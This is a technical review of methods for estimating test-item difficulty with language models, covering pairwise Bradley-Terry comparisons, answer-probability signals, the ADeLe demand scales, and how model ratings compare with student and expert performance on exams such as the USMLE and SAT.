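Raina and Gales provided early evidence for asking a model to compare questions rather than rate each one separately. They used 658 reading questions for learners of English, with difficulty scores based on test-takers' answers. ChatGPT-3.5 compared each question with 250 others, and a question's score was the number of times the model judged it harder. These scores had a Spearman correlation of 0.40 with actual difficulty, compared with 0.18 for the average of 250 absolute ratings from the same model. Both methods used 250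 calls per question, so extra computation does not explain the gap.

Counting wins works less well when each item meets only a few others, because an item may happen to face mostly hard opponents. The Bradley-Terry model, published in 1952, adjusts for this by giving each item i a score s_i and fitting all the scores together:

P(i harder than j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s_i − s_j)))

This is the Rasch model's curve with a second item in place of the test-taker, and software can fit it the same way.

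Suppose several raters compare three of the science questions, X, Y and Z. In four comparisons of X with Y, they call X harder three times. In four comparisons of Y with Z, they call Y harder three times. Nobody compares X with Z. A 75% chance corresponds to a difference of ln 3, or 1.10, so X is 1.10 above Y and Y is 1.10 above Z. If the scores must sum to zero, they are:

| Item | Score |
|---|---|
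| X | 1.10 |
| Y | 0 |
| Z | −1.10 |

The model also predicts the result for X and Z, which nobody compared. Their difference is 2.20, which implies that a rater would call X harder 90% of the time.

If the raters then compare X with Z four times and choose each item twice, no set of scores can match all three results. The best fit shrinks the scale to 0.34, 0 and −0.34. A rater's choices can even form a cycle, with X rated harder than Y, Y harder than Z, and Z harder than X. *Who can we trust?* (Qian, Sun and colleagues, 2026), which studies models that compare pieces of generated text, recommends counting such cycles to measure a rater's inconsistency. It also warns that using the raters' probabilities instead of plain choices can make the ranking worse when those probabilities contradict one another.

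As with Rasch difficulties, the zero is a convention. *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* (2025) explains that analysts can pick a reference item instead of making the scores sum to zero. Either way, the scores do not show whether the set as a whole is hard, but comparing new items with old ones of known difficulty does. An item that wins every comparison has no finite score, just as an item that every model fails has no finite Rasch difficulty. Xiong and colleagues dealt with this by adding a small penalty for extreme scores.

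*SynthRL* (2025), a paper on generating training data for visual reasoning, used Bradley-Terry scores to split benchmarks into easy, medium and hard subsets. The scores do not come with cut-offs, so an evaluator has to choose them.

### Reversing the order and limiting the pairs

Language models often favour an item because of its position in the prompt. Raina and Gales found that ChatGPT-3.5 had a 23.8% bias towards the first item. The usual remedy is to ask about each pair twice, with the order reversed. Xiong and colleagues counted a win only if the rater chose the same item both times, and otherwise gave each item half a win. Their six raters changed their answers on 14% to 31% of pairs.

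When the model's probabilities are available, Qian and colleagues average them across the two orders in which a pair of items can be shown. If the model gives item X a 70% chance of being harder than item Y when X comes first and a 50% chance when Y comes first, the corrected figure is 60%.

Comparing each pair in both orders removes the effect of position, but it can't make a poor rater accurate. On one examination, Gemma 3 27B gave the same answer in both orders for 82% of pairs, yet its overall accuracy was 53%, barely above chance.

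The number of pairs grows quickly with the number of items. The 300 science questions form 44,850 pairs, and 667 medical items form 222,111. But as the three-item example shows, a comparison also gives information about other items if a chain of comparisons connects them to the pair. Xiong and colleagues therefore compared each medical item with about 40 others, using only 13,520 pairs, or 6% of the total. They matched items at random but kept the number of comparisons per item almost equal.

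Discarding some of the comparisons showed that, for most raters, 10 to 15 per item gave about 95% of the correlation that 40 gave. For the best rater, Gemma 4 31B, the correlation with difficulty for US medical students was 0.38 with five comparisons per item, 0.41 with ten and 0.42 with forty. More comparisons don't correct a rater's systematic mistakes, and the correlation for a weak rater, Gemma 3 27B, rose only from 0.16 to 0.17.

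Ballon, Algaba and colleagues (2025) used more comparisons per item in *Estimating Problem Difficulty Without Ground Truth Using Large Language Model Comparisons*, with 36 for maths problems and 66 for reading questions. Their test was stricter in one respect, because they wanted the ranking to closely match the one that 200 comparisons per item would give. An evaluator who only wants the ranking to correlate with real difficulty as well as it can may stop earlier, because much of the remaining change in the ranking is unrelated to difficulty.

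Ballon and colleagues did not show the models any answers, because they wanted a method that would work for problems nobody can yet solve. OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the difficulty of 1,876 algebra problems from Omni-Math, a benchmark of competition mathematics, and the resulting scores had a Pearson correlation of at least 0.80 with human difficulty labels. The method also tolerated errors well, since randomly reversing 10% of the judgements reduced its correlations by less than 6%.

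The figures are impressive, but the labels are people's judgements of difficulty, which may be easier to predict than failure rates. The labels also come from problems with known solutions. Two raters could agree on which of two unsolved problems is harder and both be wrong, and nobody could check until someone solved them.

### Signals from the model's own attempt

When a model attempts an item, the prompt leaves out the correct answer. Xiong and colleagues told each model that it was taking the examination and had it reply with the letter of one option. Models that reason in text could write up to 512 tokens (words or parts of words) before answering. The researchers then took the probability of each option's letter and rescaled these probabilities to sum to 1.

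The crudest signal is whether the model chose the right option. Three others use the probabilities:

- The probability of the correct option is lower when the item is harder for the model.
- The margin is the gap between the two most probable options. A small margin means the model nearly chose differently.
- Entropy measures how widely the probability is spread over the options. The formula is −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the probability of each option. With four options, entropy runs from 0, when one option has all the probability, to 2, when all four are equally likely.

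Three invented items show how the signals differ.

| Probabilities of A, B, C, D | Correct option | Probability of correct option | Margin | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 94%, 2%, 2%, 2% | A | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.42 |
| 55%, 30%, 10%, 5% | B | 0.30 | 0.25 | 1.54 |
| 94%, 2%, 2%, 2% | B | 0.02 | 0.92 | 0.42 |

Margin and entropy do not require an answer key, but they do not distinguish a confident right answer from a confident wrong one, as in the first and last rows. The probability of the correct option does, but only if the answer key is right.

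These signals take one short call per item but require a model whose interface reveals probabilities. Without one, the evaluator can ask the same question many times and count the correct answers. Buhl (2025) did this in *The answer may vary* with 60 multiple-choice anaesthesiology questions. Five models answered each question 100 times, and Buhl compared their success rates with those of clinical fellows (doctors in specialist training).

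Llama 3.2, Grok-2, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, ChatGPT-4o and o1-preview had average scores ranging from 58% to 85%, against 57% for the fellows. Three of the five models had weak correlations with the fellows' results, of 0.28 to 0.29, and the two highest-scoring models had none. Repetition was less useful with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.2 because they gave consistent answers, and identical answers add no information beyond the first.

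Buhl suggests that models may become worse at predicting human performance as they improve. This is plausible, because the results of a model that solves nearly every item show little about which items people find hard. But with only 60 questions, a correlation of 0.28 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.03 to 0.50, so the difference between the weaker and stronger models could be partly chance. One attempted solution is to prompt a strong model to act as a weak student.

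Attempts seem more promising when the goal is to estimate difficulty for models. In *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?*, Bao, Cui and colleagues (2026) studied 500 items from each of two maths benchmarks, HARP and E2H-AMC. They defined an item's difficulty as the share of eight open-weight models that failed it, leaving out the model whose signals they were testing.

| Signal from one model | Correlation on HARP | Correlation on E2H-AMC |
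|---|---|---|
| Instability when the question is reworded | 0.53 | 0.56 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Length of the solution | 0.57 | 0.49 |
| Mean token entropy | 0.24 | 0.26 |

To measure instability, Bao and colleagues wrote each question in seven equivalent ways, including a Chinese translation and a dialogue, and counted how many of the 21 pairs of answers disagreed. Semantic entropy comes from sampling several answers to a question, grouping those with the same meaning, and calculating the entropy across the groups. Mean token entropy averages the model's uncertainty over every token of its solution. It may be a weaker measure than Xiong and colleagues' entropy, which covers only the answer options, because most tokens in a solution have little to do with whether the answer is right.

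The first three signals remained informative when Bao and colleagues looked only at items the model had solved, with average correlations of 0.44 to 0.54. In one example, Qwen3-8B correctly answered a question about complex numbers that 75% of the models failed. When the researchers reworded it, the model gave the right answer twice, a wrong one three times, and no readable answer twice. Unreadable answers count as disagreements, so part of the measured instability may come from formatting problems.

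On HARP, a correlation of about 0.5 is better than it looks, because when Bao and colleagues split the eight models into two groups of four, the groups' difficulty rankings correlated only 0.52 with each other. On E2H-AMC, the groups' rankings correlated 0.85, which leaves much more room for improvement. Solution length takes the least work of the three, because it needs only one attempt. Instability requires seven more attempts, plus the work of producing and checking the rewordings.

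### A comparison on two medical examinations

Xiong and colleagues' study is the most useful comparison of the three procedures because it applied all of them to the same 667 items from the United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE) and 528 from the Physician Assistant National Certifying Examination (PANCE). Each item's difficulty came from real examinees' answers.

The USMLE items come from a 2024 competition in which 17 teams tried to predict the items' difficulty, mostly with text features and small language models (Yaneva, North and colleagues, 2024, *Findings from the First Shared Task on Automated Prediction of Difficulty*). The best entry had a root mean squared error of 0.299, only 4% below the 0.311 obtained by predicting the average difficulty for every item. Its Spearman correlation was about 0.25.

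Two of the teams used language models' answers. One had ChatGPT-3.5 answer the questions repeatedly, sometimes with words deleted, and came second. Yaneva and colleagues suggest that difficulty was hard to predict because the examinees had similar ability and got most questions right. The examination's writers also follow rules against padding, misleading details and conspicuously long correct answers, which removes many of the surface features that might indicate difficulty.

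Xiong and colleagues used six open-weight models as raters and 13 models, including those six, as simulated examinees. Each rater gave every item one absolute rating and made the pairwise comparisons described above. The table shows Spearman correlations with real difficulty on the training items, 466 from the USMLE and 370 from the PANCE.

| Rater | USMLE, pairwise | USMLE, absolute | PANCE, pairwise | PANCE, absolute |
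|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | .424 | .349 | .439 | .411 |
| Nemotron 3 Super 120B | .396 | .263 | .348 | .249 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | .342 | .288 | .318 | .226 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano 30B | .294 | .239 | .246 | .176 |
| MedGemma 27B | .232 | .134 | .158 | .131 |
| Gemma 3 27B | .174 | .077 | .062 | .154 |

Pairwise comparison did better in 11 of the 12 cases, but the choice of rater mattered more than the format. A model's size poorly predicted how well it rated difficulty. Gemma 4, with 31 billion parameters, beat both models with about 120 billion. Even Gemma 4 ordered only about 64% of pairs correctly, although it exceeded 80% when the two items differed most in difficulty.

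The comparison of formats is not entirely fair, because pairwise judgement used about 40 times as many calls and the prompts differed in other ways. The absolute prompt cast the model as an experienced item writer, while the pairwise prompt cast it as an examinee. With only five comparisons per item, Gemma 4's pairwise correlation was still higher than its absolute one on the USMLE (.384 against .349), but slightly lower on the PANCE (.402 against .411). Pairwise comparison is probably better for these models, but how much better is uncertain.

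When models acted as simulated examinees, their answer probabilities predicted difficulty better than whether they answered correctly. On the USMLE, Mistral Small 3.1, a 24-billion-parameter model, did best, with a correlation of .327 (ignoring the sign) between its probability for the correct option and difficulty. On the PANCE, Llama 3.1 70B reached .386. The best correlations using only right or wrong answers were .270 and .269. GPT-OSS 120B was decent at rating difficulty, but when it answered the items itself, its probability for the correct option was almost uncorrelated with difficulty (.021 and .061).

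Xiong and colleagues then trained statistical models to combine the best signals with surface features such as question length, and tested them on 201 USMLE and 158 PANCE items held out from training.

| Information used | USMLE | PANCE |
|---|---|---|
| Surface features only | .228 | .100 |
| Surface features and absolute ratings | .357 | .424 |
| Surface features and attempts | .379 | .403 |
| Surface features and pairwise comparisons | .425 | .450 |
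| Surface features, pairwise comparisons and attempts | .447 | .480 |
| Surface features and all three | .436 | .494 |
| One absolute rating from Claude Opus 5 | .443 | .488 |

Adding attempts to pairwise comparisons raised the correlation by .022 on the USMLE (95% interval −.026 to .071) and by .030 on the PANCE (−.015 to .077). Using all three kinds of signal on the PANCE raised it by .044 over pairwise comparisons alone (−.008 to .099). All three intervals include zero, so the evidence that combining signals helps is weak.

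The last row may matter most to an evaluator. Claude Opus 5 rated each item once, without training on items of known difficulty, and did about as well as the best combination of signals from open-weight models. The differences were .004 on the USMLE and .005 on the PANCE, but their intervals extended roughly 0.1 in each direction, so either approach could be noticeably better. Xiong and colleagues did not include pairwise comparisons by Claude Opus 5 in this test, so it is unclear whether the strongest raters would also benefit from comparing items in pairs.

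The USMLE items had been public since 2024, and some of the models may have been trained on them. The PANCE difficulty estimates were not public, and the results for that exam were similar. Even the best predictions left most of the variation in difficulty unexplained. On the USMLE, the lowest typical error was .278, about 11% below the error from predicting the average difficulty for every item.

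### Choosing a procedure

An absolute rating from a strong model is the sensible starting point for most evaluators. It takes one call per item and needs no data on how people or models performed. Evaluators who have anchor items can add them with little effort, and token probabilities help break ties.

Pairwise comparison is most useful when the evaluator must use a weaker model. Organisations that set secure examinations, for example, may not be allowed to send unreleased items to an outside company. It also suits an evaluator who is adding items to an existing benchmark, because comparing new items with old ones puts both on the same scale. With 12 comparisons per item in both orders, pairwise comparison takes 12 times as many calls as absolute rating, and each prompt is about twice as long.

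Having models attempt the items is the natural choice for estimating difficulty for models, especially when the evaluator can run only one or two models and so cannot fit an IRT model. To use attempts to estimate difficulty for people, the evaluator has to find a model that makes enough mistakes of the right kind. Xiong and colleagues found that a different model worked best for each of their two examinations, and they needed hundreds of items of known difficulty to identify those models.

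## Rating items against written scales of demand

A single difficulty rating does not show why an item is hard. In the science benchmark, the evaluated model solved 10 of the 25 items rated 5. Suppose it solved 9 of the 12 that need obscure facts but only 1 of the 13 that need long chains of deduction. The evaluator would want to know about this difference, but all 25 items have the same rating.

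An alternative is to rate each item separately on each kind of demand it makes, such as logical reasoning or knowledge of natural science. For each kind, the rater uses a rubric that describes the levels and gives example items. The main example of this approach is ADeLe (annotated demand levels), which Zhou and colleagues introduced in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, a preprint of March 2025 that appeared in Nature in April 2026.

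### Eighteen scales

Of ADeLe's 18 scales of demand, eleven cover cognitive abilities and five cover areas of knowledge. The other two are atypicality, which is how unlikely the item is to have appeared elsewhere, and volume, which reflects how long a competent person would need to complete it. Each scale runs from level 0 (no demand) to level 5 or above, with three example items per level. A nineteenth number, unguessability, is the percentage chance that a guess would be wrong, so a question with four options normally gets 75.

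Zhou and colleagues wanted a level to mean the same thing on every scale. For knowledge, levels 1 to 5 correspond roughly to elementary, middle, high school, undergraduate and graduate education. More generally, an item's level is the smallest number L for which a group of 10^L people has at least a 95% chance of including someone who solves it. (The preprint has "highest" instead of smallest, which must be a slip, because a larger group is always more likely to include such a person.) If a share p of people can solve an item, the chance that a group of n includes at least one of them is 1 − (1 − p)^n. The levels therefore imply these shares:

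| Level | Size of group | Share of people who can solve the item |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 95% or more |
| 1 | 10 | 26% to 95% |
| 2 | 100 | 3% to 26% |
| 3 | 1,000 | 0.3% to 3% |
| 4 | 10,000 | 0.03% to 0.3% |
| 5 or above | 100,000 or more | Under 0.03% |

This was a rule of thumb for writing the rubrics. Zhou and colleagues did not give the items to groups of people to find out each item's level.

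They applied the rubrics to 16,108 items from 20 benchmarks. GPT-4o rated every item on one scale at a time. Each prompt contained the rubric and the item, and told the model to reason step by step before giving a whole number from 0 to 5. This produced 289,944 ratings. An item's 18 levels make up its demand profile. Here is the profile of a medical question about a 58-year-old man:

| Scale | What it covers | Level |
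|---|---|---|
| Applied science knowledge | Medicine, law, engineering, business | 5 |
| Natural science knowledge | Physics, chemistry, biology | 4 |
| Logical reasoning | Applying rules and procedures to premises | 3 |
| Verbal comprehension | Understanding the text | 3 |
| Atypicality | How uncommon the item is | 3 |
| Quantitative reasoning | Working with numbers | 2 |
| Formal science knowledge | Mathematics, logic, computing | 2 |
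| Attention and scan | Finding particular details | 2 |
| Identifying relevant information | Telling what helps from what does not | 2 |
| Critical thinking | Monitoring one's own thought processes | 2 |
| Volume | Time needed | 2 |
| Verbal expression | Putting ideas into words | 1 |
| Calibrating knowns and unknowns | Judging what one knows | 1 |
| Conceptualisation and abstraction | Building new concepts, using analogies | 0 |
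| Mind modelling | Reasoning about what others believe or want | 0 |
| Spatio-physical reasoning | Positions and movements of objects | 0 |
| Everyday knowledge | What most adults in a society know | 0 |
| Social science knowledge | History, psychology, literature | 0 |

According to these ratings, the question is hard mainly because of the medical knowledge it requires, and the arithmetic is fairly easy. A rater who is asked only for overall difficulty might give this question the same score as an olympiad geometry problem that requires no medical knowledge.

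Profiles can also help explain why a model does worse on one set of items than on another. One of DeepSeek's smaller reasoning models, R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, solved 62% of the easy problems in OlymMATH, a set of olympiad-style maths problems, and 13% of the hard ones. In the supplement to the Nature paper, Zhou and colleagues report that the easy problems are mostly at level 3 for logical and quantitative reasoning and the hard ones mostly at level 4, with smaller changes in most other demands. By contrast, the proof-writing version of RIMO, another olympiad benchmark, requires much more verbal expression and self-monitoring than the numerical version, but only slightly more reasoning. Lower scores on the proofs are therefore weak evidence that a model reasons badly.

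### Reading off a model's ability

To measure a model's knowledge of natural science, Zhou and colleagues grouped items by their level on that scale and calculated the share the model solved at each level. They left out any item with a higher level on another scale, because the other demand might have caused a failure. The medical question therefore counts towards applied science knowledge but not natural science knowledge. These exclusions left 3,785 items, with 57 at level 2, 663 at level 3, 2,366 at level 4 and 699 at level 5.

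A model's ability is the level at which an S-shaped curve, fitted to the share of items it solves at each level, falls to 50%. For a model with an ability of 4, the curve therefore predicts that it solves half of the items at level 4, not most of them. Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct had an ability of 4.3, so the curve predicts that it solves somewhat more than half of the items at level 4 and fewer than half at level 5.

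The 50% reading works less well for very weak and very strong models. Zhou and colleagues calculate ability as the area under the curve, which equals the 50% point only if success starts near 100% at level 0. Some of the oldest models start well below that. A curve that starts below 50% has no 50% point, but its area still gives the model a positive ability. For strong models, the curve may not reach 50% until after level 5, where there are no separate levels to fit. To fit the curve, Zhou and colleagues assume that success drops to zero at an imaginary level 20 and give this assumption half of the total weight, so abilities well above 5 depend partly on it.

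Zhou and colleagues also describe the levels as a ratio scale, like length, on which level 4 is twice as demanding as level 2. They take this to mean that the log-odds of success halve when demand doubles. Log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio between the chance of success and the chance of failure, and they are 0 when success is 50%. Repeated halving never reaches 0, so if this rule held exactly, success could never fall to 50% and no model would have an ability, which is the demand level at which its success is 50%. Evaluators are safer treating the levels as ordered categories.

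### Agreement among people and with GPT-4o

Five of the paper's co-authors checked GPT-4o's ratings on 50 items per scale, or 900 in total. Three of the five rated each item. When their ratings differed by two levels or more, they discussed the item until they agreed; they settled smaller differences by majority vote. Zhou and colleagues then compared these consensus ratings with GPT-4o's.

| Comparison | Average agreement (r_WG) | Range across the 18 scales |
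|---|---|---|
| Among the people, before discussion | 0.83 | 0.70 to 0.91 |
| The people's consensus and GPT-4o | 0.86 | 0.75 to 0.94 |

The preprint's results section calls the GPT-4o figures Spearman correlations, but its methods section and the Nature supplement both label the same numbers r_WG. Unlike Spearman correlation, r_WG measures how close the raters' ratings of each item are:

r_WG = 1 − (variance of the ratings) / (variance if every level were equally likely)

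With six levels, the variance in the denominator is 35/12, or 2.92. Two ratings that differ by one level have a sample variance of 0.5, which gives an r_WG of 0.83. A two-level difference gives 0.31. An average of 0.86 could therefore arise if GPT-4o was one level away from the consensus on about 80% of items and matched it exactly on the rest. Values above 0.7 conventionally count as good agreement, but one level on these scales is supposed to be a tenfold difference in how many people can solve an item.

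The supplement gives examples of larger disagreements. For a question that asked for the results of fertilization, the human raters put the demand for applied science knowledge at 0 and GPT-4o put it at 4, probably because GPT-4o counted the topic as medicine and the people counted it as biology. GPT-4o also agreed least with the consensus on this scale. Defining the boundaries between areas of knowledge more clearly might help more than using a better rater.

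The check would be stronger with raters who had not worked on the project. The five raters also reported problems including tiredness and items beyond their expertise.

### Predicting success on single items

If the levels capture what makes items hard, they should predict which items a model will solve. Zhou and colleagues tested this on 15 language models, including GPT-4o, OpenAI's o1 and Llama-3.1-405B. For each model, they trained a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, to turn an item's 18 levels and its unguessability into a probability of success.

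They compared it with two predictors that used the text of the question instead. One was a random forest trained on word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent words' meanings. The other was a small language model, Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuned to predict success. The table shows each predictor's AUROC, with calibration error in brackets. Calibration error is the average gap between the predicted probabilities and the shares of items actually solved, so lower is better.

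| Items to predict | Demand levels | Word embeddings | Fine-tuned Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| New items from familiar tasks | 0.839 (0.011) | 0.805 (0.032) | 0.840 (0.043) |
| Items from new tasks | 0.810 (0.022) | 0.740 (0.047) | 0.788 (0.075) |
| Items from new benchmarks | 0.747 (0.037) | 0.480 (0.114) | 0.692 (0.121) |

These figures are averages over the 15 models, weighted toward the more accurate ones. On familiar tasks, the demand levels were no better than the fine-tuned model at distinguishing solved items from failed ones, although their probabilities were more accurate. They had an advantage on new benchmarks, where the word embeddings did worse than chance. But the demand levels predicted some models' results much less well there than on familiar tasks. For o1, the AUROC fell from 0.853 to 0.710.

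Microsoft's web article about the research, *ADeLe*, reports about 88% accuracy for models such as GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B. This figure seems to be the AUROC on familiar tasks, which was 0.88 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for the Llama model. AUROC is different from accuracy, which is the share of predictions that are correct. Predicting that GPT-4o would solve every item would be 71% accurate but have an AUROC of only 0.5.

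A single difficulty rating is the most useful baseline for an evaluator choosing between rating methods. Zhou and colleagues asked GPT-4o to rate each item's difficulty from 1 to 5 and trained a random forest on that rating alone. Its AUROC was 0.729 on familiar tasks, 0.704 on new tasks and 0.699 on new benchmarks. (The supplement's captions appear to swap the last two tests.) The demand levels therefore beat the single rating by 0.11 on familiar tasks but by only 0.05 on new benchmarks. That is a small gain for 18 times as many calls, so the better reason to use the scales is that they suggest why a model fails.

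Many of the scales also overlap. A forest that used only the six most informative of the 19 numbers had an AUROC of 0.811 on familiar tasks and 0.742 on new benchmarks, close to the results with all 19. With only atypicality, volume and unguessability, the AUROC on familiar tasks was 0.742, slightly higher than with the single difficulty rating. Some of ADeLe's predictive success therefore comes from how familiar, long or guessable an item is rather than from the reasoning or knowledge it requires.

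The random forest learns directly from the demand levels and the model's right and wrong answers, without using the model's abilities. Zhou and colleagues also tried predicting success from the abilities, using the Rasch formula on each scale with the demand in place of the difficulty. For example, with an ability of 4.3 in natural science knowledge, Llama-3.1-405B would have a 57% chance of meeting a demand of 4. They combined the chances for the 18 scales with the chance of guessing correctly, using a type of average that gives low values extra weight. The best version had an AUROC of 0.757, so the abilities are informative, but ADeLe's headline figures come from the random forest.

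Rating the 300 science questions on all 18 scales would take 5,400 calls. An evaluator who mainly wants to know whether failures come from missing knowledge or from poor reasoning could use just the rubrics for natural science knowledge, logical reasoning and quantitative reasoning, which would take 900 calls.

### Are the scales independent of the models tested?

Zhou and colleagues describe a model's abilities in ADeLe as "completely independent of other LLMs". ADeLe takes an item's level from a rubric and a model's ability only from that model's answers, so testing another model changes neither. In item response theory, by contrast, difficulty and ability both depend on which models are included in the fit.

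The number of items at each level should not much affect a model's ability score. Llama-3.1-405B solved 62% of the items used for its natural science curve, and its ability score was 4.3. If an evaluator added 500 copies of every level 5 item, the model's average would fall below 40%, but its ability score would stay at 4.3 because it would still solve the same share of items at each level.

This argument covers changes in the number of items at each level, but not changes in which items they are. Suppose that in one benchmark, every item at level 4 for natural science knowledge also needs logical reasoning at level 4, while in another, such items need hardly any reasoning. A model that knows a lot of science but reasons poorly would get a lower score for science knowledge on the first benchmark. The supplement acknowledges that the abilities depend on how the demands are correlated across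 the items.

Language models also influenced which items are in the collection. Zhou and colleagues included only benchmarks on which models at about GPT-4's level scored below 75%. They later removed about 12% of the remaining items because two language models did not clearly agree on whether GPT-4o had answered them correctly. GPT-4o also rated the items and was one of the 15 models evaluated.

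Replacing GPT-4o as the rater made little difference if the replacement was strong enough. DeepSeek-V3's ratings had an average r_WG of 0.83 with the human consensus, and Llama-3.1-8B's had 0.74. On new benchmarks, the forests trained on their ratings had AUROCs of 0.739 and 0.714, compared with 0.747 for GPT-4o's. When GPT-4o rated 200 multiple-choice questions again with the options in a different order, its new ratings had an r_WG of 0.92 with the old ones.

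The usefulness of each scale varies between models. Logical reasoning was the second most informative of the 19 numbers for predicting the Llama models' results and the fifth for OpenAI's models, but it was not among the top ten for DeepSeek's distilled models. On 17 of the 18 scales, success fell as the level rose among items for which that scale was the main demand. The exception was spatio-physical reasoning, for which the collection has few suitable items. Evaluators should therefore check that a model's success falls as the level rises before using the curve to estimate its ability.

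This check matters most for newer models. All 15 models date from January 2025 or earlier, and the best of them already solved a good share of the level 5 items. The preprint proposes a second rubric that would divide the top level into levels 5 to 10, along with harder items to fill them. Without such items, ability estimates for today's models would depend heavily on the assumption that success falls to zero at level 20. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) applies the existing rubrics in a study of propensities, or models' tendencies to behave in certain ways, but this does not test the ratings.

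Each level on the scales stands for a share of people who can solve an item, so the scales would depend on people even if they were fully independent of models. GPT-4o judged those levels from the text. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) tries to give them a firmer basis by starting from items that people have answered. It then adjusts the results, with the help of a language model's estimates, for differences between the people tested and the world's population. This gives an estimated share p of the world's population who would solve the item, and the item's difficulty is −log(p). In base 10, an item that 1% of the world could solve has a difficulty of 2, and one that 0.1% could solve has a difficulty of 3.

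## Checking difficulty ratings against how people perform

Test developers measure an item's difficulty by field testing it on a sample of people. If 300 students attempt an item and half succeed, the success rate has a standard error of 2.9 percentage points. In a test whose items have true success rates with a standard deviation of 15 points, perfect predictions would correlate about 0.98 with rates measured this precisely. Over 300 medical students answered each of the public USMLE items, so measurement noise can't explain why models rate the difficulty of those items poorly.

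### How well experts predict difficulty

Teachers' and test writers' estimates of an item's difficulty are predictions, and Kolesnikova and colleagues review how accurate they are. In one study, individual experts' estimates of how many test-takers would succeed correlated with the real results at 0.40 to 0.85. In another, averages over several experts correlated at 0.72 to 0.83, but in a third, correlations for groups of experts were below 0.50 even after extensive training. Experts who set pass marks have a harder task, because they must imagine a candidate who only just deserves to pass. In one study of this task, correlations for individual judges ranged from 0.03 to 0.80.

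Averaging several experts' estimates gives a better measure of difficulty than one expert's estimate because individual mistakes partly cancel. If each expert's estimates correlate 0.5 with real difficulty and their errors are independent, the average of four experts correlates 0.76 and the average of ten correlates 0.88. Real experts share some of their mistakes, so the gain is usually smaller. They can also disagree a great deal, as the ten physicians who rated medical flashcards did. A fair test therefore compares a single model rating with one expert's rating, and an average of many model ratings with a panel's average.

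By that standard, the three models that Kolesnikova and colleagues tested on primary-school maths did well. Averaged over all prompts and topics, the correlations with pupils' results were 0.63 to 0.67 for GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3 235B. This is within the range for individual experts but below most of the expert panels. The experts judged different items, though, so the comparison is loose. The review cites one study that compared models and professors on the same items, which came from university exams on neural networks and machine learning. The models did better than the professors in that study, although their correlations were only 0.05 to 0.35.

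### Twenty-one models on four examinations

Li and colleagues published the broadest comparison of model ratings with student performance in December 2025, covering 21 models and four sets of examination items. The models received each item with its correct answer and estimated how difficult it would be for students. The table shows Spearman correlations between these estimates and the difficulty measured in field tests.

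| Examination | Items | Average rater | Best rater | Difficulty from the models' own answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| USMLE (medicine) | 667 | 0.13 | 0.36 (GPT-5) | 0.13 |
| Cambridge (reading, for learners of English) | 793 | 0.30 | 0.49 (GPT-4.1) | 0.31 |
| SAT reading and writing (US college admission) | 1,338 | 0.29 | 0.50 (DeepSeek-R1) | 0.30 |
| SAT maths | 1,385 | 0.41 | 0.56 (Qwen2.5-32B) | 0.39 |

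The overall average was 0.28, which is low, but it includes old and small models such as Llama 2 7B (0.04) that few evaluators would choose as raters. GPT-4.1 was the best overall at 0.44, while GPT-5, a newer and stronger model, reached only 0.34. The more advanced models' ratings bunched towards the easy end of the scale, and the raters resembled one another more than they resembled students.

For the last column, Li and colleagues had the models answer the items without the answer key and fitted a Rasch model to the results. They describe the resulting difficulty estimates as even further from students' difficulty than the ratings are. The table supports only the weaker conclusion that these estimates do about as well as the average rater and worse than the good ones. One reason is that most of the items were easy for the models. Of the USMLE items, 76% were solved by at least 90% of the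 models. Among the third of items that were hardest for students, the figure was 70%.

Li and colleagues also checked whether a model's ratings predicted its own mistakes. The average AUROC was 0.56, where 0.5 is chance, and GPT-5 had the highest at 0.67. The raters were estimating difficulty for students, with the answer in view, so these scores don't show that models lack insight into their own limits, although Li and colleagues take them as evidence of it. A model that knew its own weaknesses perfectly would still score about 0.5 if students' mistakes had nothing to do with its own. GPT-5's result is also based on few mistakes, such as about 33 on the 793 Cambridge items. An evaluator can conclude that ratings of difficulty for students poorly predict which items the rater will fail.

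### Asking the model to play a student

If a model is too capable to predict what students find hard, one possible remedy is to tell it to act as a weaker student. Li and colleagues tried this by giving models brief descriptions of a weak, an average or a strong student, both when the models answered items and when they rated them.

Asking the models to answer as a weak student barely changed their accuracy. GPT-5's accuracy on SAT maths fell from 92.4% to 91.4%, while GPT-4o's on the USMLE rose from 95.2% to 96.0%. *LLMs Struggle to Measure What Distinguishes Students of Different Proficiency Levels* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with 42 models on the Cambridge items. Only eight models scored lowest as the weak student and highest as the strong one, and the average gap between those two roles was 0.56 percentage points. More detailed instructions about which mistakes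 to make might work better, but the evaluator would need to know which mistakes students make.

The roles had more effect on ratings. *Can LLMs Really Understand Item Difficulty Levels?* (Wang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) reports separate results for each role on 1,338 reading and writing items. These appear to be the same SAT items, and the two papers share several authors, so the results can be compared but are not independent.

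| Rater | No role | Weak student | Average student | Strong student | Average of all four ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.57 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.51 | 0.60 |

No single role helped both models, but the average of the four ratings had a higher correlation than any one of them. Across all four examinations, averaging raised GPT-5's correlation from 0.34 to 0.47 and GPT-4.1's from 0.44 to 0.51. Li and colleagues attribute the gain to random errors cancelling rather than to successful role-play. Averaging also breaks ties, because an average can take more values than a single rating. Li and colleagues did not report a comparison with four ratings from the same prompt, so it is unclear whether using different roles helped more than repeating one prompt would have.

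Averaging ratings from different models is less reliable. On SAT maths, combining the 14 best raters raised the correlation from 0.56 to 0.66, and adding weaker ones then lowered it. On the USMLE, adding raters lowered the correlation from the start. An evaluator without student data also wouldn't know which raters were best.

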